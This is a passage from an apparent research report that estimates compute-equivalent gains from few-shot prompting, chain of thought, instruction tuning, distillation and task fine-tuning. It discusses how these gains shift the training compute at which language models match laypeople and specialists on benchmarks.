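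Two estimates of another gain that grows with scale show how uncertain such a narrowing becomes outside the measured range. Early work by Kaplan and colleagues led developers to train large models on relatively little text, until the Chinchilla study recommended more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the gain from this switch at 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and at 4 for models on the scale of PaLM. A human range spanning those two scales would narrow by about 0.4 orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the same switch gives a gain of about 25 at the compute of PaLM's largest model. With that figure at the upper end, the range would narrow by more than one order of magnitude. Both calculations start from published scaling laws, so the disagreement does not come from noisy test scores.

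*Rethinking LLM Advancement* distinguishes compute-dependent from compute-independent advances by comparing a new method with its predecessor at two levels of compute. A similar check would work here, comparing a bare model with an enhanced one near each human line. According to the paper, the benefits of compute-dependent methods can emerge gradually, without a universal threshold, so measuring at two points would give the change in width but not necessarily the shape of the curve between those points.

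The two gains can also differ only up to a limit, because as long as enhanced models improve with compute, they must reach the layperson's score before the specialist's. In the invented example, the gain at the specialist line must therefore be less than 100 times the gain at the lay line. Estimates that break this limit must contain an error, or come from methods or tests that should not be plotted on the same chart.

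Some gains are smaller for larger models, which widens the range between the crossing points. Davidson and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on a larger model's answers cannot improve the largest models, because they have no better model to learn from. If the gain were 50 at the lay line and 2 at the specialist line, the crossing points in the example would be 2 × 10²² and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the width would be 3.4 orders of magnitude.

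### Mixed comparisons

The last row of the table does not involve any unusual technique. It takes the lay crossing point from older bare models and the specialist crossing point from newer models with a constant gain of 10. This makes the width appear to be 1, although it is 2 for bare models and enhanced models alike. A developer who used only bare models or only enhanced ones would need a hundredfold increase in compute to cross the range, rather than a tenfold one.

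The error grows with the gain. A gain of 100 would make the two crossing points coincide, and a larger gain would make specialists seem easier to match than laypeople. The opposite mixture, with enhanced models at the lay line and bare models at the specialist line, gives an apparent width of 3.

This mistake is easy to make with collections of published scores because compute and methods have improved together. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes one mechanism. Developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, perhaps in small experiments, so those with better methods may also use more compute. A statistical fit without data on the quality of the methods then attributes some of their effect to compute, which makes the scaling curve too steep.

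Ho and colleagues give a way to gauge the size of the effect. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a common training recipe, the slope k averaged 0.168. It rose to 0.22 when they pooled all models with known training compute, and they attribute this kind of upward bias to better methods. On their scale, GPT-4 and the strongest setting of GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, which corresponds to 2.7 orders of magnitude of compute using the within-family slope but only 2.1 using the pooled slope.

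The true error could be smaller or larger than this. The three families had slopes of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20, so the same distance would be between 2.3 and 3.8 orders of magnitude, depending on the family. Fitting each family separately removes the bias but leaves few models in each fit.

The scores also mix test conditions. Ho and colleagues took many of them from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for every model on a test. When a model had several scores under different conditions, they kept the highest, but they left out systems that developers had tuned heavily for one test. These choices are reasonable for ranking the best available systems, but finding a crossing point requires constant conditions along the whole curve.

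### When bare models never reach the line

Suppose the bare models in the example level off at 55 per cent, while enhanced models reach 65 per cent at 10²⁵ FLOP. The technique then creates a specialist crossing point where the bare models had none. The gain is undefined at the specialist line, so there is no finite shift to calculate and no bare width to compare with the enhanced one. The enhanced width is still well defined, because it requires only that the enhanced curve reach both lines.

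It is hard to tell a curve that has levelled off from one that has yet to rise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models, by how performance changed with scale. On some tasks, including 8 of the 13 visual reasoning tasks, every model scored about as well as guessing would. Other tasks were "emergent", meaning that larger models succeeded where smaller ones had shown no sign of progress. Flat performance across the models tested so far is therefore weak evidence that larger models will never do better.

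A bound is safer in such cases. If the largest bare model tested was trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and still scored below 65 per cent, and smaller bare models did no better, the gain at the specialist line is more than 100 and the shift is more than two orders of magnitude. Similarly, if even the smallest enhanced model beats the layperson, its training compute is only an upper limit on the lay crossing point.

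### From compute to years

If training compute grows by a factor g each year, a gain of G is worth

log₁₀ G / log₁₀ g years

of that growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth for frontier language models, those with the largest training runs, at a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, a gain of 10 is worth 1.4 years. A separate summary by Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly factor, which puts the answer between 1.3 and 1.7 years.

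In the invented example, bare models would take 2.9 years to go from the lay line to the specialist line. The constant gain brings both crossing dates forward by 1.4 years and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The growing gain brings the lay date forward by five months and the specialist date by 2.4 years, so the gap shrinks to about ten months.

These conversions assume that the technique was always available. Suppose instead that developers discover a technique with the constant gain of 10 when the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bare models passed the lay line long before, so that date does not move. Enhanced models of that size are already past the specialist line, which bare models would have reached five months later. The technique therefore brings specialist performance forward by five months instead of 1.4 years.

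Historical dates therefore mix methods, as the last row of the table does. If the technique had arrived when the largest training run was between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the best systems would have crossed the human range in 1.4 years. That figure would be historically accurate, but it would be a poor basis for predicting the next test unless another technique with an equally large gain arrived in time.

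The growth rate is another source of error, because the trend for the largest training runs does not apply to every developer or period.

| Assumed growth of training compute | Factor per year | Time for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| As for the largest language-model runs since 2020 | 5 | 1.4 years |
| As for the total power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| As for most leading models in the 2.5 years after GPT-4 | under 1.6 | more than 5 years |
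| As for chip performance per dollar, with constant spending | 1.49 | 5.8 years |

The last row applies to a developer with a fixed budget, for whom a tenfold gain saves almost six years of waiting for cheaper chips. The second row may eventually describe the largest developers. Epoch AI notes that they have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI computing power because they use only part of it. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend more closely on chip production.

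The third row shows that the most capable models need not be those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If training compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have increased more than fiftyfold over that period. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because new methods of training models to reason offered better returns than more pretraining.

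Developers who find a cheap substitute for pretraining may postpone a larger training run. If they do, the gain replaces some of the growth in compute. Converting the gain into years assumes that the technique doesn't affect this growth, so adding those years to the old trend overstates progress.

The figure of 1.4 years assumes that compute keeps growing at 5 times a year and that all other methods stay fixed. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of about 6 a year, though the slopes of different model families allow anything from 1 to 50. Together, the two trends are equivalent to multiplying compute by 30 each year, so a gain of 10 is worth about eight months. Part of that factor of 6 comes from techniques such as reasoning training, so a gain from one of those techniques is also counted in the yearly rate it is compared with.

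## Solved examples and chain of thought in the prompt

Some of the earliest estimates of compute-equivalent gain are for techniques that change only the prompt and require no further training. A tester can put solved examples before the question, or get the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

### Solved examples

A language model continues the text it receives. In *few-shot prompting*, the tester writes several solved examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, and ends with an untranslated English sentence. A French translation is the most likely continuation, so the model writes one. Answering a prompt takes only forward passes, which don't change the model's weights (its parameters), so the examples don't help with later prompts that leave them out.

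Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted within its limit of 2,048 tokens. They left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The model has to process the examples along with each question. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, in three cases, this multiplied the compute needed for an answer by between 5 and 50.

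All the GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of their sizes equals the ratio of their training compute. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the model with 6.7 billion parameters did better with even one example in the prompt than the model with 175 billion did with none. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain above 26. On PhysicalQA, which tests everyday knowledge of physical objects, and CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the smaller model with examples only matched the next size up, 13 billion parameters, without them. That suggests a gain of about 2.

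The scores on individual tasks make both figures look less reliable. One SuperGLUE task, WiC, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, but models without examples scored zero, which means their answers were not in the expected form. Examples corrected the form, and this counts towards the gain even if the models understood the words no better. On COPA, a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, examples raised the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score only from 80 to 83 per cent. The 13-billion-parameter model, which is about twice the size, scored 84 per cent without examples, so the compute-equivalent gain on this task was below 2.

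On PhysicalQA, the estimate is based on comparing a larger model given one example with a smaller model given several. Both scored 77.8 per cent. But the smaller model scored 78.0 with no examples, so examples did not help it. They did help the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters and rose from 78.5 with no examples to 79.9 with several. Brown and colleagues found that the difference between prompts with and without examples often grew with model size, so this gain would narrow the human range.

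The format problem also affects comparisons with people. Brown and colleagues note that crowd workers commonly see one demonstration of a task before they start. If people are shown what an answer should look like and the model is not, the curve measured without examples overestimates the training compute needed to match people, for a reason that has little to do with skill.

### Writing out the steps

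A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence (96 in GPT-3). If the model has to answer immediately, this limits how many consecutive steps it can take, however long the problem is. If it first writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, each intermediate result becomes part of the input for later tokens, and later passes through the layers can build on it.

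Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary solved example gives only the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought example first explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the chain-of-thought example it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

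The benefit of chain of thought seems to depend on intermediate results that the model can use while it is still working, rather than on extra computation alone. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed before answering, scores stayed about the same as with ordinary examples. Scores were also about the same when the reasoning came after the answer.

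Their baseline already contained solved examples, so they measured what the reasoning adds to few-shot prompting. Kojima and Gu (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, later obtained step-by-step reasoning without solved examples by adding only the phrase "Let's think step by step".

### The estimates from PaLM

The clearest early results come from two collections of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and the easier MAWPS. The table gives the percentage of problems that each PaLM model solved with ordinary examples and with chain-of-thought examples.

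| PaLM model (parameters) | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, chain of thought | MAWPS, ordinary | MAWPS, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 79.2 | 93.3 |

On both tests, the 62-billion-parameter model with chain of thought beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it, which had about nine times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain at about 9. On MAWPS the two scores are close, and a straight line through the scores of the two larger models without chain of thought gives a similar gain, 10. On GSM8K the smaller model scored much higher, so 9 is only a lower bound. A straight line would put the gain there near 200, mainly because scores without chain of thought improved so slowly as the models grew.

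The largest gain came from a task that asks for the last letters of the words in a name, joined together ("Lady Gaga" becomes "ya"). Chain of thought improved the smallest PaLM model on this task by more than a 67-fold increase in size did. With names longer than those in the examples, the lower bound on the gain fell to 9. Gains on other tests were much smaller. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, the straight-line method gives a gain of 1.7 for the 62-billion-parameter model, and on SVAMP, a similar set, that model did slightly worse with chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain of thought used up to ten times as much compute per answer, based on how much longer the written reasoning was than the bare answer.

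In these results, the gain on MAWPS grows with scale. Linear interpolation between the scores of neighbouring bare models puts it at about 1.3 for the smallest model and 10 for the middle one. Chain of thought raised those models' scores to 30.5 and 80.3 per cent. Bare models would need about 60 times as much compute (1.8 orders of magnitude) to go from the lower score to the higher, while models with chain of thought needed about 8 times as much (0.9 orders of magnitude). If a layperson and a specialist scored about 30 and 80 per cent on such a test, chain of thought would have halved the width of the human range in orders of magnitude.

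However, models of similar size can gain very different amounts. On GSM8K, Google's LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters gained 8 points, while a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion gained 31. The score also depends on who writes the examples. On a task that involved tracking coin flips, it was 99.6 per cent with one researcher's examples and 71.4 per cent with another's.

Wei and colleagues also suggest that chain of thought helps most where the scaling curve is fairly flat. Flat curves inflate compute-equivalent gains, so the gain from chain of thought is hardest to measure on the tests where it works best.

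### The lower estimate

Davidson and colleagues made their second estimate from scores that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023 for another family of models. Apart from the meaningless 0.05 on AQuA, the gains ranged from 1.2 on MMLU to 2 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short scene.

PaLM's inefficient training explains part of the gap between the two estimates. With the rough correction used earlier, the gain on MAWPS would be closer to 3 than to 9, not far above the upper end of the second estimate.

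The type of task matters too. Most of Lanham and colleagues' tests cover knowledge, common sense or reading, where a problem may not break down into steps. Only AQuA also appears in the PaLM results. We can't sensibly calculate a compute-equivalent gain on AQuA for either model family, because without chain of thought the largest model did no better than the next size down. But chain of thought added more than ten points to the largest model in both families. This agreement on the one shared test suggests that the choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement between the two sets of results.

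The second estimate uses a line through only two model sizes, 52 and 175 billion parameters, although Davidson and colleagues' method calls for at least three. It also assumes that both models trained on the same number of tokens. Gains of 1.2 to 2 mean that chain of thought added between 15 and 57 per cent as many points as moving from the smaller model to the larger one. If the larger model scored slightly low on a test by chance, the calculated gain for that test would be too high. The figures are good evidence that the gains on these tests were small, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a gain of 1.3 from one of 1.5.

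### Where reasoning in the prompt helps

Broader evidence supports the view that the gain from chain of thought depends on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

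They then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, while tests of common sense and reading comprehension showed little or no change. On MMLU, up to 95 per cent of the total improvement came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Most MMLU subjects involve little calculation, which fits the gain of only 1.2 on MMLU in the second estimate.

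Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Chain of thought helped mainly with carrying it out, such as doing the arithmetic once the equations were set up. It should therefore shift the crossing points a lot on a test that separates laypeople from specialists by how many steps of calculation they can manage, and only a little on one that separates them by what they know.

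Sprague and colleagues used a different baseline from the PaLM experiments. In 2022, PaLM would have answered immediately if the prompt hadn't led it to reason first. By 2024, models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning by default when given a reasoning problem, so the researchers had to tell them to answer immediately to measure a score without it.

### Prompts for models that already reason

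If a model reasons by default, asking it to reason should add little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on GSM8K for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mathstral specialises in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training in reasoning. The table gives their scores in per cent.

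| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Mathstral (7 billion) | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |

The phrase still added 14 points for Llama but only about 2 for the others. Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract the model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style and layout.

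Scoring rules can distort the measured effect of examples. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0 per cent when a program looked for answers in the dataset's own format, and 86.9 per cent when the researchers asked the model to state its final number. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar fault in widely used testing software. The software took the last number in a response as the answer, although they had asked models to put the answer in a box. This made prompts without examples look worse than they were.

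After correcting the fault, Cheng and colleagues told models to reason step by step and tested them with and without worked examples. The examples clearly helped two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, and the very small LLaMA3.2-1B, but gave little or no benefit to most newer models. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model about a fifth the size of the older two, did best without examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to the larger Qwen2.5 models, so these models seem to have relied mostly on the instruction.

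Results vary more outside mathematics. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on one level of a spatial reasoning test from 10.2 to 42.7 per cent. GPT-4o, Gemini and some smaller open models lost points at that level or harder ones. On the hardest level, most models also produced far fewer answers in the required data format, apparently because the reasoning used up the space allowed for a response.

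More elaborate prompts can help one model and harm another. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, gave GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model GPT-5-mini eight problems about competition between firms. Telling the models to commit to a method before starting raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.21 on a ten-point scale and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. Telling them to state principles, make predictions and then decide lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.40 and raised GPT-5-mini's by 0.31. Eight problems are too few to measure the size of these effects precisely, but the reversal appeared on most of them.

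The evidence for a declining benefit is strongest for worked examples in school and competition mathematics, and for small and medium-sized models. None of these studies tests the leading models of late 2026. Those models generally reason before they answer, so a prompt that only asks for reasoning should add little to their scores. More specific instructions may still matter.

### Curves that mix old and new models

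Asking a model to reason now helps less because developers have trained models to reason without being asked. Reasoning itself can still help even when the prompt gain falls towards 1. Sprague and colleagues found large gains on mathematics when they compared reasoning with an immediate answer.

This makes the term "bare model" ambiguous. When given only a question, older models answer immediately, while newer ones reason first. Fitting one scaling curve to both counts the gain from reasoning as an effect of training compute, so the curve rises too steeply and the human range looks too narrow.

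In the GSM8K comparison of three models, the gap between Mathstral and Llama depends on the prompt. Mathstral leads by 16.5 points with the question alone and by 4.7 with "Let's think step by step", but Llama leads by 6.1 with worked examples. On a curve that rises 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, like the invented one used earlier, the difference between Mathstral's two leads is equivalent to a factor of about 6 in compute. Using the same prompt for every model does not remove the problem, because the same words can help one model and hinder another.

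Published scores can also understate what newer models can do. According to Pushkin and colleagues, developers still often report results with worked examples in the prompt. Mathstral's official score on GSM8K is 77.1 per cent, 6.7 points below its score with the question alone. If a collection includes many such scores for newer models, its curve will be too shallow at the upper end and will overestimate the training compute needed to match the specialist.

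Adding PaLM's ninefold gain to a newer model's ordinary score is also an error. It counts chain of thought twice, because the newer model's score already includes it. The ninefold gain applies to models that answer immediately unless the prompt asks for reasoning.

To keep conditions constant along the curve, testers could make every model answer immediately, which isolates what pretraining contributes. They could instead let every model reason first, and put similar effort into finding the best prompt for each. The second option seems better for comparisons with people, who can also think before they answer, but it requires retesting older models because many of their published scores come from immediate answers.

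The effect of chain of thought on the width may also have changed since 2022. The PaLM results suggest that it narrows the range, because small models gained so little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size at which chain of thought starts to work is falling, as developers fine-tune models for it. If models near the lay line now benefit almost as much as those near the specialist line, chain of thought narrows the range less. But on hard specialist material, a model may still need considerable ability before chain of thought helps much. *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, found that a step-by-step prompt gave little help to the weakest of ten models without reasoning training.

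## Fine-tuning on instructions, subject matter and the test task

Models that reason without being asked learned to do so through fine-tuning. A prompt affects only the answer that follows it, but fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effects last. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, to improve their performance in a subject or to prepare them for a kind of test. Fine-tuning produced the largest compute-equivalent gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

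### Instructions and human preferences

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may write more questions, because its training text includes exam papers. *Instruction tuning* corrects this. Developers pair instructions with good responses. The model reads each instruction and predicts the response token by token, and training adjusts the parameters to make that response more likely. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, applied to different text.

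Learning from human preferences takes three further steps. First, the model writes several responses to the same instruction and people judge which are better, so they don't have to write an ideal response themselves. Second, another model, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to predict how highly a person would rate a response. Finally, the first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

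*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how Ouyang and colleagues used both methods to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Davidson and colleagues estimate that 16 passes through about 13,000 human demonstrations took 0.14 per cent of GPT-3's pretraining compute, and that reinforcement learning on 256,000 responses took another 0.17 per cent. Training the reward model took a negligible amount, so the total was about 0.3 per cent.

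Human judges preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain over GPT-3 with a suitable prompt. Training on demonstrations improved the judges' ratings more than making the model 30 times larger did. Learning from preferences then improved them more than making the model 130 times larger did. Multiplying the two gives a gain of more than 3,900.

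The product extrapolates beyond the comparisons it is based on. It implies that a prompted GPT-3 would need about 5 trillion parameters to match the small InstructGPT, and nobody had trained such a model. A direct comparison between the smallest and largest models supports only a figure of "more than 130".

Even that figure is weak evidence of general ability, because InstructGPT was trained to satisfy the judges' preferences. Its reward model predicted human ratings, reinforcement learning raised the predicted ratings, and human ratings then served as the test. GPT-3 was pretrained only to predict text, and more pretraining did little to raise its ratings. Adding a prompt raised them more than making the model 130 times larger did. When ratings without a prompt rise so little with scale, almost any real improvement appears equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

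The small InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on two summarising tests, CNN/DM and TLDR, which gives a compute-equivalent gain above 130 on each. Much of what human judges like in a response also raises scores on these tests. On many other language tests, InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3, so the training compute at which models match people on those tests would hardly change.

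Chung and colleagues trained Google's Flan models on existing language datasets reworded as instructions (*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, 2022). Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt note that many influential instruction collections, including an earlier Flan collection, contain or partly derive from the practice material that accompanies tests (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025). A higher score after this kind of instruction tuning may therefore reflect practice as well as a better grasp of instructions. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate a compute-equivalent gain for Flan.

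### Mathematics and science texts

Minerva is a version of PaLM that had to learn science and mathematics as well as a way of responding. Ordinary programs for cleaning web text often remove the symbols and layout that give a formula its meaning. Minerva's developers changed the cleaning process to keep them, then trained PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of the resulting text. The extra training took about 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a share roughly thirty times InstructGPT's.

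Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains by fitting a straight line to the bare PaLM models' scores:

| Test | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science and mathematics) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions from MMLU) | 5 | 12 |

Majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer, seems to multiply the gain by 700 on MATH and by only 1.2 on GSM8K. Most of that contrast comes from the formula. On a straight line, the points gained are proportional to the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain. The base-10 logarithms of the two MATH figures are 3.2 and 6.1. If both figures describe a model of the same size, fine-tuning and voting together added a little less than twice as many points as fine-tuning alone, which is a substantial improvement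 but far smaller than a factor of 700.

Davidson and colleagues distrust the highest values because they depend on extending the line far beyond the actual PaLM models. A direct comparison is more reliable. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on both MATH and OCWCourses, which supports a gain above 67, although the reservations about PaLM's inefficient training still apply. On the two easier tests, the line stays close to the measured scores, so a gain of about 5 from fine-tuning is plausible.

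Minerva also shows how hard it is to say where pretraining ends. Its extra training used the same text prediction as pretraining, but on better-chosen text. If a developer puts the same documents into the original training run, the bare model already has the benefit and the separate gain disappears. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that does this deliberately, by selecting pretraining documents according to their similarity to the practice questions of chosen tests. Models trained this way for standard tests did very well on them but lost some of their broader abilities.

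### Learning from a stronger model

Orca is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to imitate responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its developers gave those two models a large and varied set of complex questions and asked for detailed explanations. The fine-tuning took about 2.5 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the LLaMA model. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, and Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain at about 10.

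Orca's training compute, about 8 × 10²² FLOP, excludes the compute used to train its teacher models. GPT-4 alone took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the common estimate, some 250 times as much. Once a large model exists, others can reproduce part of its ability in a small one with much less compute. The gain therefore describes the compute needed to reproduce abilities that a larger model already has.

The leading model has no better teacher, so this method cannot put it further ahead. A student trained this way, called a distilled model, may reach the specialist's score with little training compute, but usually only after a larger model has reached it or come close. On a chart without dates, the distilled model would make the specialist crossing point look lower than it was for the first developer to reach it.

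A model can improve without a stronger teacher if there is another way to tell good answers from bad ones. Haluptzok and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions on a computer, and fine-tuned the models on those that worked. For the smallest model, this helped more than moving to a model with 22 times the training compute. In a separate experiment, training a small model on a larger one's solutions raised its score from 7.5 to 21.5 per cent without the check and to 38.2 per cent with it. This kind of check is possible for programs and some mathematics, but not for many of the judgements that specialists make.

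### Where an ability first appears

The most useful experiments for the human range fine-tune a whole series of models, which shows how the curve moves. Snell, Wallace and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), using tests on which small models score no better than chance. They tested copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at intervals during pretraining, once with solved examples in the prompt and once after fine-tuning on the task.

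Instead of training compute, they used each copy's *loss*, its error in predicting text, which falls as training goes on. They described the scores with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the steepness of the rise. E, the point of emergence, is the loss at which scores begin to improve. On both MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning moved this point towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Models of different sizes with the same loss behaved alike.

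This regularity allowed Snell and colleagues to run the argument backwards. They fine-tuned copies of the smallest model on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a second formula,

E = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants. Reducing D to the handful of examples in a prompt gives a prediction of where models without fine-tuning will begin to improve. They checked the predictions against the two larger models. On MMLU and GSM8K the method worked about four times ahead in training compute, and on two other language tests about twice ahead.

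Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 of the true loss. Because loss changes slowly with compute, a difference of 0.1 at around 5 × 10²² FLOP corresponds to a factor of 5 to 9 in training compute by the Chinchilla formula, though this conversion is rough because the formula comes from other models. So a prediction could count as successful even if its error, converted to compute, was larger than the fourfold lead it was supposed to give. Many of the actual errors were much smaller.

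All three Llama 2 models failed almost completely at APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. From the models' scores after fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues predicted that the family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this prediction, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured a similar shift directly in training compute. They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from tests other than MMLU and estimated the training compute at which MMLU scores began to rise above guessing. The last column gives the reduction in that compute.

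| Fine-tuning examples | Training compute at which MMLU scores begin to rise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | none |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.3 times |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 12 times |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 23 times |

A factor of 23 is almost 1.4 orders of magnitude. The lay crossing point probably moves by a similar amount, because the crowd workers' MMLU score of 34.5 per cent is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The models in this study scored well below the experts' estimated 89.8 per cent, and the gain from fine-tuning may not be as large at high scores. If it is smaller, fine-tuning would move the specialist crossing point less than the lay one and so widen the human range.

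Whether it does may depend on why fine-tuning works, which Snell and colleagues leave open. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that further pretraining would have brought about, or it may reveal an ability the model already has. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, supports the second view. It argues that training after pretraining mostly extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the model. One example it gives is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged. Another is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can achieve more than fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions.

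The essay also cites contrary evidence from one project, whose models kept improving with up to 14.3 million mathematical training examples. That looks more like learning new skills. Both effects seem real. A few thousand multiple-choice questions from other tests can hardly teach the contents of MMLU's many subjects, but Minerva's 118 gigabytes of technical text could well have taught new mathematics. If fine-tuning only brings out what a model already knows, its benefit should stop growing once the model can use all that knowledge, and a developer who wants specialist performance would still need the pretraining.

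### The same preparation for old and new models

Differences in preparation become a serious problem when a scaling curve includes models from different years. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on its actual questions, *training on the test task*. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. By late 2023 it was becoming common even in pretraining. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instructions in their pretraining data. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some documents to resemble question answering, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 compared test scores when choosing their mixture of pretraining text.

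To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, and fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is the score, C the training compute and r the score from guessing. The constant c marks where scores begin to rise, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal training compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

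They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model trained on the data three times, which took very little compute compared with its pretraining. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only slightly. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance.

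In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the original gap by fine-tuning only the older models and comparing them with the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed these leads too.

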